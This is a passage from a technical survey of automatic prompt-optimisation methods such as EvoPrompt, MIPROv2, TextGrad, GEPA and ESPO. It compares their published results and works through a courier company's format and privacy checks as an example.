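where $s_i$ is its score and $N$ is the size of the population. A language model then combines the parents into one prompt (crossover) and changes some of the wording (mutation). After producing $N$ children, the program keeps the best $N$ prompts from parents and children together.

Crossover suits constraints. If one of the courier company's prompts fixes the JSON format and another removes the customers' names, their child could do both. But good instructions don't always combine well. In OPRO's tests, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, while an instruction that merged the two scored only 49.4%.

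A second version of EvoPrompt borrows from differential evolution, a method for optimising lists of numbers. The language model finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts and merges them into the best prompt so far. It leaves shared wording alone on the assumption that wording found in two surviving prompts probably helps. The model then crosses the result with an existing prompt, and the new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. On seven text-classification datasets with the small model Alpaca-7B, this version averaged 77.1%, compared with 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for human-written instructions.

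EvoPrompt depends heavily on its starting prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it from two generic instructions on GSM8K, both versions of EvoPrompt made performance worse. The test was harsh because EvoPrompt is designed to start from good human prompts, but a developer with a new set of constraints may not have any.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both the task prompts and the instructions for changing them. Each member of the population has a task prompt $P$ and a mutation prompt $M$, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". The language model produces a new task prompt from $M$ and $P$, and occasionally rewrites $M$ as well. For selection, the program draws two members at random and replaces the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other.

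Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, ahead of OPRO's 80.2%. However, it applied two prompts in sequence to each question, so its higher score may not come from a better search. The selection rule is also sensitive to luck because Promptbreeder scores each prompt on a random batch of 100 examples. If it scores two prompts with true accuracies of 80% and 75% on separate batches, the worse one will score higher about one time in five and overwrite the better one.

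### Training a prompt generator

Reinforcement learning can also produce prompts. The task model's weights stay fixed, and the training changes a second model, the generator. If the generator has weights $\theta$ and writes prompt $p$ with probability $\pi_\theta(p)$, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(p) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p)\big]$$

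Here $R(p)$ is the prompt's score and $b$ is a baseline, such as the recent average score. Prompts that score above the baseline become more likely, and the others less likely.

RLPrompt (2022) trains a small network to pick a prompt one token at a time. Its prompts are often ungrammatical because the score doesn't reward readable text. StablePrompt (2024) trains a full language model instead. According to Chen's *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), this model reads a few randomly chosen examples and proposes prompts, which StablePrompt scores on a batch of training data. StablePrompt keeps the best prompts in a queue and updates the model with a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Chen says ordinary PPO tends to collapse on this task, which the variant is meant to prevent.

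The main drawback is that the developer needs a generator with accessible weights and the hardware to train it, which removes part of the reason for searching over prompts. Chen used a graphics card with 80 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter generator. When he froze the generator and kept its best prompts, accuracy on text classification changed by at most half a point.

### Joint search over instructions and examples

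These methods mainly search for instructions, but good examples in the prompt can help just as much, and the best examples may depend on the instruction. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and examples together. It is part of DSPy, a framework in which the developer builds a program from modules, each with named inputs and outputs, and the software assembles the prompts. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced the original MIPRO in 2024.

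Suppose the courier company's program has two modules, one that summarises a delivery record and one that translates the note for foreign customers. MIPROv2 would then work as follows (the numbers are made up).

1. It runs the starting program on training records and keeps the runs whose outputs pass the checks. The inputs and outputs of each module in those runs become examples, which it groups into six alternative sets per module.
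2. A language model reads a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the examples, and drafts six instructions for each module.
3. Each module now has 6 × 6 = 36 possible prompts, so the program has 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations. MIPROv2 tries a few of these, each on a small batch of validation records.
4. It fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts which combinations will score well.
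5. It uses the surrogate to choose the next combination, scores that on another small batch and updates the surrogate.
6. At intervals, it runs the combination with the best average so far on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, it returns the one with the best full score.

Cui and colleagues identify the surrogate as a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which splits past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and estimates how often each choice occurs in each group. It then looks for a combination $c$ with a high ratio $\ell(c)/g(c)$, where $\ell(c)$ is the estimated probability of $c$ among the high-scoring trials and $g(c)$ is its estimated probability among the others. An instruction that appears in half of the high-scoring trials and a tenth of the others would get many more trials.

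MIPROv2 can only choose among the instructions it drafted at the start. If none of them mentions the customer's name, the surrogate can't add the missing rule. The first step can also fail under strict constraints, because a starting program that never passes every check supplies no examples. Examples also make prompts longer, which raises the cost of every later request. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, Chen reports an optimised prompt of 1,893 tokens for MIPROv2, against 259 for a simple generate-and-select search.

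ReElicit, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses a surrogate that can lead to new instructions. The optimiser model proposes a few features that might explain why past prompts scored differently, such as how firmly a prompt controls the answer format, and rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score along with its uncertainty. It picks a promising, untried set of ratings, and the optimiser model writes a prompt to match.

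### Preferences in place of scores

For some requirements, such as a courteous tone, a person can easily say which of two outputs is better but would struggle to give either a consistent score. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) built a method for this situation in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*. The input is a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, a person compares two outputs for the same input, one from each of two prompts, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a hidden quality $u(p)$ for every prompt from these choices, on the assumption that

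$$P(p \text{ beats } q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(p) - u(q))}}$$

People will compare only a limited number of pairs, so the choice of pairs is important. The method uses a duelling-bandit rule, which balances testing the apparent best prompt against learning about uncertain ones. The first prompt in each pair has the highest estimated quality, and the second has the highest estimate after the rule adds a bonus for uncertainty.

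Suppose prompt A has an estimated quality of 1.2, B has 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.8, and C has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Adding the uncertainty to each estimate shows that B could be as good as 1.7 and C only 0.6, so the person compares A with B. Comparing A with C would waste effort, since C has little chance of being the best prompt.

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, so human preferences would be a poor substitute for the checker on the courier company's three rules. They would be more useful for deciding which of several compliant prompts produces the most helpful notes.

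### More candidates or better measurements

Every method has to divide its budget between trying new candidates and measuring each one accurately. Suppose the courier company can run 1,000 rollouts, and the candidates' true all-pass rates have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The company scores every candidate on the same number of records and keeps the highest scorer, breaking ties at random. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions, the winner's expected true rate is as follows.

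| Candidates | Records per candidate | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.81 |

If the company tests each candidate on one record, about 700 score 100%, and choosing among them is little better than picking a prompt at random. If it uses 200 records each, it measures the candidates very accurately but has only five to choose from. Results vary little across the middle of the table, so the exact split isn't critical if the company avoids the extremes.

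A search can do better by testing candidates in stages, as the common loop does with its small trial. For example, it could test 50 candidates on 10 records each and then the best 10 on another 50 records each, which also uses 1,000 rollouts. APE filters its pool this way, and MIPROv2's small batches serve the same purpose. Cui and colleagues describe methods that go further by using a bandit algorithm to decide, after each result, which prompt to measure next.

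When later candidates build on earlier ones, the number of rounds also matters. Yang and colleagues varied how many instructions OPRO wrote per round from 1 to 16, keeping the total fixed, and found that eight worked best overall. Larger rounds leave fewer chances to learn from the scores, while very small ones make the search unstable.

Scoring every candidate on the same records removes some of the noise, because a difficult record lowers all their scores. OPRO does this, but the search can then favour prompts that happen to suit those records. Promptbreeder uses fresh random batches, which reduce that risk but make comparisons noisier.

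### What changes when the score counts violations

Most of these methods were first tested on questions with known answers. A violation signal, the result a checker returns for a constraint, differs from a score based on known answers in ways that both help and hinder the search.

Simple checks take almost no computation, so nearly all of it goes into running the task model. Program verifiers are an exception, since a single proof can take minutes. Simple checks are also repeatable. If the company decides that a leaked name should count five times as much as before, it can rescore every stored output in seconds without generating any again. An LLM judge would need another call for each output and might score the same output differently. Even with repeatable checks, a prompt's score can vary between runs if the task model picks its words at random, because the outputs themselves will differ.

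The main difficulty is that candidates often tie at zero or at the maximum score. Suppose two candidates have true all-pass rates of 1% and 3%, and the company tests each on 20 records. Both will score zero about 44% of the time. Near the top, candidates with true rates of 98% and 99% will both get perfect scores about 55% of the time. Tied scores give the search no basis for choosing the better candidate.

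Tied scores affect each method differently. APE picks a winner arbitrarily, and OPRO's sorted list has no meaningful order. EvoPrompt's formula for choosing parents divides zero by zero when the whole population scores zero. In reinforcement learning, the gradient vanishes if the baseline is the batch's average score. MIPROv2 can't separate good trials from bad ones.

When candidate prompts score near zero, partial credit such as the violation rate can break ties. Zhou and colleagues considered another finer-grained score for weak candidates, the probability that the task model assigns to the correct answer. This score tracked test accuracy less well than counting correct answers did, and it needs a reference answer, which a word limit or a ban on names doesn't provide.

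When prompts reach the maximum score, partial credit can't separate them because there are no failures left to count. Testing on more records, or on deliberately difficult ones, may reveal differences. If it doesn't, the developer can stop or choose among the tied prompts by another measure, such as length or the quality of the notes. Yang and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L already had 100% training accuracy with an empty instruction on a task about people's schedules, and they reported no optimised prompts for that model on the task.

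### Recent comparisons

The large gains of 2022 and 2023 came from models that had to be prompted to do things current models do unprompted, such as working through a problem in steps. More recent comparisons show smaller differences between the methods. Lin and colleagues adapted APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder to a setting where the search can test only 30 prompts and receives one score for each. They ran each method 30 times on ten reasoning and knowledge tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the task model.

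In pairwise comparisons of final scores, OPRO matched or beat the other methods 58% of the time on average, APE 56% and Promptbreeder 40%. The score history that had greatly helped OPRO in 2023 gave it almost no advantage over APE here. ReElicit came first with 81%, but its developers ran the comparison, and it makes more calls to the optimiser model. Thirty prompts allow only five rounds after the starting batch, which is very few for an evolutionary method like Promptbreeder. The final scores come from the same questions that guided the search, not from a separate test set.

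Chen gave MIPROv2 a much larger budget, averaging 3,936 rollouts per task. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 50.2 to 56.9 and Qwen3-8B's from 51.1 to 57.6. GEPA, which also gives the optimiser model written feedback on failures, reached 61.1 and 62.5 with the same budget. On IFBench, the task most like the courier company's problem, MIPROv2 improved GPT-4.1-mini from 48.1 to 51.2, slightly ahead of GEPA's 49.8, but left Qwen3-8B at 38.6. Each result comes from a single run, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

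## Search guided by written accounts of failures

The courier company's checker has to find each violation in a batch of summaries to count them, so it can also report which record failed, which rule the summary broke and which words broke it. Some optimisers give the optimiser model this written account, called textual feedback, along with the score.

### One revision, step by step

In this invented example, the company's current prompt is "Return only a JSON object with the fields status, time and note. Use at most 50 words. Leave out the customer's name." On ten training records, six of the 30 checks fail, each in a different summary, so the violation rate is 0.20 and the all-pass rate is 40%. Four of the checker's six messages resemble the first line below, and two resemble the second.

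`Record 3, name rule: "Maria Keller" found in note: "Signed for by Maria Keller."`

`Record 8, length rule: 61 words, limit 50. Note: "First attempt 2 March, nobody home. Second attempt ..."`

The optimiser model reads the messages, the prompt, the records and the summaries, then writes a diagnosis. All four leaked names come from parcels that the customer signed for, so the task model seems to treat the signature as a delivery detail. Both long summaries describe several delivery attempts. The optimiser model then adds two sentences to the prompt: "If the customer signed for the parcel, write 'signed for by the customer'. If there were several delivery attempts, describe only the last."

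On the same ten records, only one check now fails, on a 53-word summary. The violation rate has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.03, and the all-pass rate has risen to 90%. These figures are biased in the new prompt's favour because the edit was based on these records, so the company still has to test the prompt on the validation set.

A score of 0.20 alone would have been much less useful than the messages, because six of 30 checks can fail in 593,775 ways, all giving the same score. With only the score, the optimiser model might have rewritten the JSON instruction, which was already working. Separate violation rates for each rule would have shown that the problem was with names, but the prompt already had a rule about names, and only the messages show that it fails on signatures.

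However, the messages don't show why the prompt led to the failures. The optimiser model's explanation is a guess that only another run can test.

### Criticising a batch of errors

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi, an early optimiser of this kind, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. It carries a small set of prompts, called a beam, from one round to the next. With the default settings, each round goes as follows.

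1. ProTeGi runs a prompt from the beam on 64 training examples and collects the errors.
2. A language model reads four of the errors at a time and writes four criticisms of the prompt.
3. For each criticism, the model edits the prompt to fix the problem, then paraphrases the result twice. Four criticisms therefore produce 12 candidates.
4. ProTeGi keeps a random eight candidates for each prompt in the beam, tests them and carries the best four into the next round.

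Testing 32 candidates thoroughly would be expensive, so ProTeGi uses a bandit algorithm to decide which to test next. One version picks the candidate $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is its average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples used to test it, $t$ is the number of testing rounds so far and $c$ is a constant. The second term is largest for candidates with few tests, so one unlucky result doesn't eliminate a good prompt. Another version tests all the surviving candidates on more and more examples, dropping the worst each time.

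Over six rounds with GPT-3.5-turbo, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks, including hate speech detection. It scored 3.9% higher than a search based on APE, which generates prompt variations without using information about errors. The reported scores are the best among the final prompts, so they are probably somewhat too high.

Keeping several candidate prompts in a beam seems to help. On a sarcasm-detection test, the beam search scored 0.88, compared with 0.87 for one round of edits and 0.85 for repeatedly revising a single prompt. A criticism can lead the search in the wrong direction, and the beam leaves other prompts to continue from.

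### Passing criticism back through a pipeline

Many systems call a language model several times, so a mistake that a checker finds at the end may have started much earlier. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by passing criticism backward from the final output to the prompts. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), which proposes step-by-step checks on this process, TextGrad treats a system as a graph in which the nodes are pieces of text, such as prompts or code, and the links show which text depends on which.

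Suppose the checker finds the customer's name in the translation from the company's two-module program. TextGrad queries a language model about how the translation should change, and the output is to remove the name. A second query covers how the original note should change to make that possible, and a third covers how the summariser's prompt should change to produce such a note. Each query after the first includes the previous answer. The model then rewrites the prompt in response to a final query.

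This procedure imitates backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each weight in a neural network affects the error. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}$$

where $L$ is the error, $y$ is the output and $p$ is the quantity to adjust. In TextGrad, $p$ is a prompt and the derivatives are written comments. Instead of multiplying them, a language model reads one comment and uses it to write the next.

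*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) points out that when a step has several inputs, TextGrad as originally described generates criticism of each one without taking the others into account. If the company's translator received both a note and a glossary, TextGrad might suggest changes to the note when the error came from the glossary.

*LLM-AutoDiff* (2025), available in the AdalFlow software library, extends the idea to systems that mix language models with ordinary programs. A program that removes duplicate records has no prompt to revise, so LLM-AutoDiff passes the feedback through to the components before it. It can handle a verifier in the middle of a pipeline the same way. The LAD-VF system for checking robot plans uses AdalFlow.

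LLM-AutoDiff also records the order of the feedback when a system calls the same component more than once. For example, the summariser's first draft might contain the customer's name, and its second might remove the name but exceed 50 words. From the order, the optimiser model can infer that the length problem appeared during the repair. Otherwise, it would receive two complaints about one prompt with nothing to connect them.

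### Why these are not real gradients

Researchers often call this feedback a "textual gradient", but it is only written advice. In numerical optimisation, moving a short distance $\alpha$ against the gradient of a smooth function gives

$$L(\theta - \alpha \nabla L) \approx L(\theta) - \alpha \|\nabla L\|^2$$

so the error $L$ falls if the gradient isn't zero and $\alpha$ is small enough. No such result exists for text. An edit to a prompt has no defined size, and a sensible criticism can lead to a prompt with more violations than before.

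In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the feedback behaves like a gradient. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, they gave the optimiser wrong answers labelled as correct. A true gradient calculated from wrong answers should point the search in the wrong direction, but test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets.

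Melcer and colleagues also replaced TextGrad's chain of questions with a single request to rewrite the prompt. The chain did significantly better on the logic puzzles, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the other two datasets. Their explanation is that prompt optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep answers short, and rarely draws on any particular question.

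With 30 runs per setting, the experiment had only a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could have missed modest ones. Removing the right answers altogether lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, which suggests that some information about them helps. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any data also worked on two of the datasets, although feedback usually did better.

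These results are fairly encouraging for format constraints, because general advice about format is what the developer needs. But they don't show that a faulty checker is harmless. If the company's checker counted words incorrectly and kept reporting that the summaries were too long, the optimiser model would probably keep shortening them.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) follows the common loop and tests each new prompt on only three training examples before it can join the pool. If the system has several modules, GEPA revises them in turn. The developer supplies a feedback function that returns a score and an explanation. For IFBench, the benchmark of checkable instructions, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation that listed which constraints the output met and which it failed.

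For each revision, the optimiser model reads the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning on the three examples, together with the feedback. Its instructions tell it to include in the new prompt any specialised facts about the task and any strategy that worked.

GEPA stores each candidate's score on every validation example. It chooses which candidate to revise from a Pareto set that treats each example as a separate measure, so it doesn't always choose the best one overall. Suppose the company has three candidates and four validation records, and each score is the share of rules that a summary satisfies.

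| Candidate | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

GEPA finds the top candidates for each record, including ties. It then drops C, because A does at least as well on every record and better on record 1. A has the top score on three records and B on two, so GEPA selects A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average than A, but it is the only candidate that handles record 4, and its wording may contain something useful. However, a lucky output on a single record can keep a poor candidate in the set.

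Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B as the task model. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 points for a beam of four candidates. On IFBench, always revising the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same prompt but have improved different modules. If one of the company's candidates has a better summariser and another has a better translator, the merged system takes both. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, and the IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the unoptimised prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging needs to happen at different times for different models.

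### GEPA's headline results

The main experiments covered six tasks, including mathematics, instruction-following and protecting private information. The figures below are average scores without merging.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

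GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) on average, and 19 points higher on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as "up to 20%". But GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 38 points to GEPA's 32.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But that prompt could be identified as the best only after the full search, which used 3,593 rollouts. Averaged over the six tasks, GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation set.

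GEPA also beat MIPROv2, by an average of about 7 points with each model. The advantage of over 10% that Agrawal and colleagues report applies to the best cases, such as a 12-point gain on AIME with Qwen3 8B. With GPT-4.1 Mini, running GEPA on all six tasks cost $86, compared with $76 for MIPROv2.

Written feedback does not account for all of this advantage. On the four tasks in the selection experiment, MIPROv2 averaged 55.1 with Qwen3 8B, while the version of GEPA that always revised its best candidate averaged 54.9. That version still used the feedback, so much of GEPA's advantage on those tasks seems to come from how it chooses which prompt to revise. Chen has also found that simpler searches can match GEPA. Still, GEPA has proved adaptable. Misu and colleagues used it for Java specifications by supplying a verifier's results as feedback.

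### Wrong diagnoses

The optimiser model may blame the wrong part of a system. Suppose the company's summariser marks a returned parcel as "delivered", and the translator repeats the mistake. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong as criticism is passed back through the system. The criticism may become so vague ("be more accurate") that the summariser's prompt never receives a useful correction. Or the translator may be told to correct the status, which it can only do by guessing. An error by the translator can also lead to changes in a summariser that was working well.

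TextResNet keeps each component's input alongside what the component adds, so that a language model can compare the two and separate criticism of the component from criticism of its input. If only the component is at fault, TextResNet does not pass the feedback to earlier components. It also revises the components that introduce the most errors more often than the others.

To test the diagnoses, Huang and colleagues shuffled the first component's outputs between questions, so that the later components received irrelevant text. At the last component, TextResNet correctly identified the input as the source of the error in 96% of cases.

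In Huang and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, which used a pipeline of five components, TextGrad lowered the score from 33.9 to 24.9, while TextResNet raised it to 46.2. On their other three benchmarks, TextResNet led TextGrad by between 0.4 and 3.4 points. But TextGrad raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 62.3 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-4.1 Mini and a different pipeline.

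Better routing of criticism explains only part of the HotpotQA result. When Huang and colleagues added the features one at a time, separating the two kinds of criticism contributed 4.5 points, and stopping feedback at the faulty component another 1.0. Keeping the inputs contributed 7.3 points, and concentrating revisions on the weakest components 8.5.

### Rules that pile up

An optimiser that is given a few failures at a time tends to add a rule for each. After several rounds, the company's prompt might have separate rules about names in signatures, greetings and email addresses, although "Always write 'the customer' instead of a name" would cover all three. Longer prompts cost more to run, and the rules may contradict each other.

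Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, attribute this growth partly to small samples. If a kind of failure accounts for a share $q$ of all errors, and the optimiser model reads $m$ random errors per round, the probability of missing that kind for $T$ rounds is

$$(1-q)^{mT}$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $m = 3$, this is 73% after one round and still 4% after ten. Meanwhile, the optimiser model may write several narrow rules for a single problem.

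ESPO (Error-Structured Prompt Optimization) instead begins with every error in the training set. The optimiser model sorts them into three to seven patterns and proposes a cause and a remedy for each. In a test on classifying tweets by sentiment, it sorted 16 errors into five patterns. One pattern consisted of factual sports reports that the task model had labelled positive because they contained words like "wins".

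ESPO then writes candidates in four ways: revising the prompt to address the patterns, condensing it, weakening rules that apply too broadly, and adding relevant facts from the failed examples. After two rounds of combining and refining the best candidates, it draws 20 random resamples of the validation set with replacement. The candidate that wins the most resamples becomes the final prompt, with ties going to the shorter one.

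Liu and colleagues compared ESPO with GEPA on seven benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both task model and optimiser model. Both methods started from deliberately poor prompts. Across three random seeds, ESPO averaged 74.55% and GEPA 70.74%, a difference of 3.81 points. In the main run, ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's, averaging 1,004 characters against 1,878. When both methods started from good prompts, ESPO's lead was slightly larger, at 4.79 points.

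The largest difference came from a formatting problem. With Qwen3 32B as the task model on the school mathematics set GSM8K, the starting prompt scored 15.0%, GEPA reached 35.4% and ESPO reached 91.4%. According to Liu and colleagues, the model's answers didn't match the required format, and ESPO's diagnosis identified this while GEPA only partly fixed it. A format checker could report this kind of failure directly.

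Long prompts do not appear to have been the main reason for GEPA's lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues limited prompt length, GEPA's prompts became 38% shorter, but average accuracy barely changed, from 70.91% to 71.00%. Most of the extra text was therefore probably redundant rather than harmful. A length limit is reasonable for a developer who only wants to reduce costs, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 4.2 points.

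Diagnosing errors seems to be a more useful part of ESPO than resampling. When Liu and colleagues added one feature at a time to GEPA, diagnosing all the errors raised average accuracy by 2.3 points and resampling raised it by 1.6, though these results come from single runs. The case for resampling is also weaker in principle, because twenty resamples of the same 30 validation examples contain no new information about how a prompt will perform elsewhere. A developer whose checker is easy to run would do better to test the final candidate prompts on more examples.

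In the worst case, extra text in a prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME problems. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a prompt with a strict answer format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer.

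### Repairs that break what worked

A new instruction can also remove or weaken an old one. If the company's optimiser model shortens the prompt to fix the word count, it might delete the rule about names, and the search would have to rediscover it later. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they took prompts optimised for GPT-3.5-turbo and continued the search on GPT-4o using PromptAgent, an optimiser that learns from errors. On questions about a table of penguins, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.3%.

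GEPA's trial on three examples gives limited protection against harmful edits. If an edit breaks 10% of the outputs that used to pass, there is a 73% chance that three random examples will show no damage. The validation set is much more likely to reveal the problem. With a checker, the developer can also compare results rule by rule, which shows whether an edit fixed five long summaries but introduced two leaked names.

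Davari and colleagues' method, TRAS (Textual Regularization with Aggregated Signals), also learns from successes. A language model reads examples that the task model got right and lists the parts of the prompt to keep. The optimiser model receives this list along with the criticism. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) had already added feedback from correct examples to a search based on ProTeGi.

TRAS also addresses randomness in the criticism, since a language model given the same errors twice may identify different parts of the prompt as the cause. It collects several criticisms of the same errors and uses a language model to combine them, keeping the points that recur. It treats feedback from successes the same way.

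In tests on five reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged over five runs, TRAS outperformed PromptAgent by 3.5 to 11.2 points. Using only the feedback from successes gave gains of 1.8 to 9.5 points, and only combining several criticisms gave 1.0 to 5.7 points. TRAS also needed slightly fewer model calls, which fits the idea that it uses fewer of them to rediscover deleted instructions. When Davari and colleagues used TRAS to move the penguin prompt to GPT-4o, accuracy rose to 98.0% instead of falling.

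Feedback from successes worked best when it began after three or four rounds, because earlier use preserved parts of a weak starting prompt. Combining about six criticisms gave the best results, while combining eight or more produced summaries too general to be useful. When the starting prompt was already good, Davari and colleagues combined only two criticisms and used feedback from successes starting in the first round.

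## Experiments with format and instruction checks

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a model's answers were right. Several studies from 2026 also checked whether the answers followed format requirements or other instructions. Their results can be used to compare prompt search with simpler remedies, such as repairing the output in code.

### Correct answers in valid JSON

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, tested an optimiser called AloLab on mathematics problems that required a JSON answer. Each output needed a `reasoning` field and an `answer` field, and counted as a success only if the JSON was valid and the answer was right. The task models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4o was tested only on GSM8K, the easier of the two datasets. The harder one, MATH, has advanced problems from seven branches of mathematics.

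A run of AloLab has four rounds, called epochs.

1. AloLab runs the current prompt on 150 problems from GSM8K or 350 from MATH, and a program checks each output for valid JSON and a correct answer.
2. The optimiser model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the outputs and their results, and lists recurring failures and successes.
3. In a second request, the same model rewrites the prompt to fix the failures while keeping what works. It also receives the history of earlier attempts.

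The first epoch tests the starting prompt, and the other three test rewrites. AloLab then keeps the prompt with the best score on 100 or 150 validation problems. One run on GSM8K takes about 1,000 rollouts. Galeone and colleagues did five runs for each model and dataset, and scored the final prompts on 1,319 test problems from GSM8K and 5,000 from MATH. A person wrote the short starting prompt without seeing any of the models' outputs. The figures below are the percentages of outputs that were both correct and valid, and those for the optimised prompts are averages over the five runs.

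| Task model | GSM8K, short prompt | GSM8K, optimised | MATH, short prompt | MATH, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 84.2 | 8.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 95.2 | not tested | not tested |

For the three small models, 29 of the 30 runs scored significantly higher than the short prompt. The exception was a run with Qwen on GSM8K. Its second prompt produced almost no valid JSON, later prompts did not recover, and the run ended at 74.3%, the same score as the short prompt.

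Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero on GSM8K because both put their JSON inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines with three backticks that marks a block of code. The JSON inside was usually fine, but a strict parser rejects the whole output because of the backticks. In response to these failures, the optimiser model added a rule to output "ONLY a raw JSON object" with no code blocks. That rewrite alone raised Gemma's validation score from 0% to about 80%.

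Llama's problem on MATH was harder to spot. The short prompt suggested writing formulas in LaTeX, whose commands begin with a backslash. Backslashes have a special meaning in JSON, so more than half of the outputs failed the format check. The optimiser model replaced this suggestion with an instruction to use plain forms such as "3/4" and "sqrt(5)", rather than explaining how to escape the backslashes. The share of valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the share that were also correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. This is a good solution as long as the program reading the answers accepts the plain forms. Qwen had a similar backslash problem, which AloLab fixed in only three of five runs.

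### How much depends on the optimiser model

Galeone and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on Llama with a much weaker optimiser model, Claude 3 Haiku. The average fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from less than 1 point to 21.8 points. Two of the five runs produced prompts about as good as Sonnet's, while the other three stayed below 50%.

A developer with only a weak optimiser model could therefore run the search several times and keep the prompt with the best validation score. If two runs in five succeed, at least one of five will succeed about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.6^5$). Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate well, but the calculation shows why averaging over runs can make a weak optimiser look worse than it would be in practice.

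In another test, the optimiser model was not told which task model it was writing for. Scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The task model's outputs seem to contain most of what the optimiser model needs.

### Repairing the output in code

The table overstates the case for prompt search because the short prompt is a weak baseline. A developer who looked at a single output would have seen Gemma's code fence and could have added the same rule by hand, although Galeone and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted the fences without observing the model. The researchers all work for Alomana, where they built AloLab.

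A developer could also leave the prompt unchanged and remove the fence in code. The study includes a lenient parser, which looks for the answer even when the JSON is invalid. On GSM8K with the short prompt, it found correct answers in 88.4% of Gemma's outputs and 95.7% of GPT-4o's, slightly above the optimised prompts' scores of 87.4% and 95.2%. The lenient parser accepts more than fenced JSON, so code that only removes fences might recover slightly fewer answers. Still, the large gains for these two models come mostly from fixing a defect that a few lines of code can repair.

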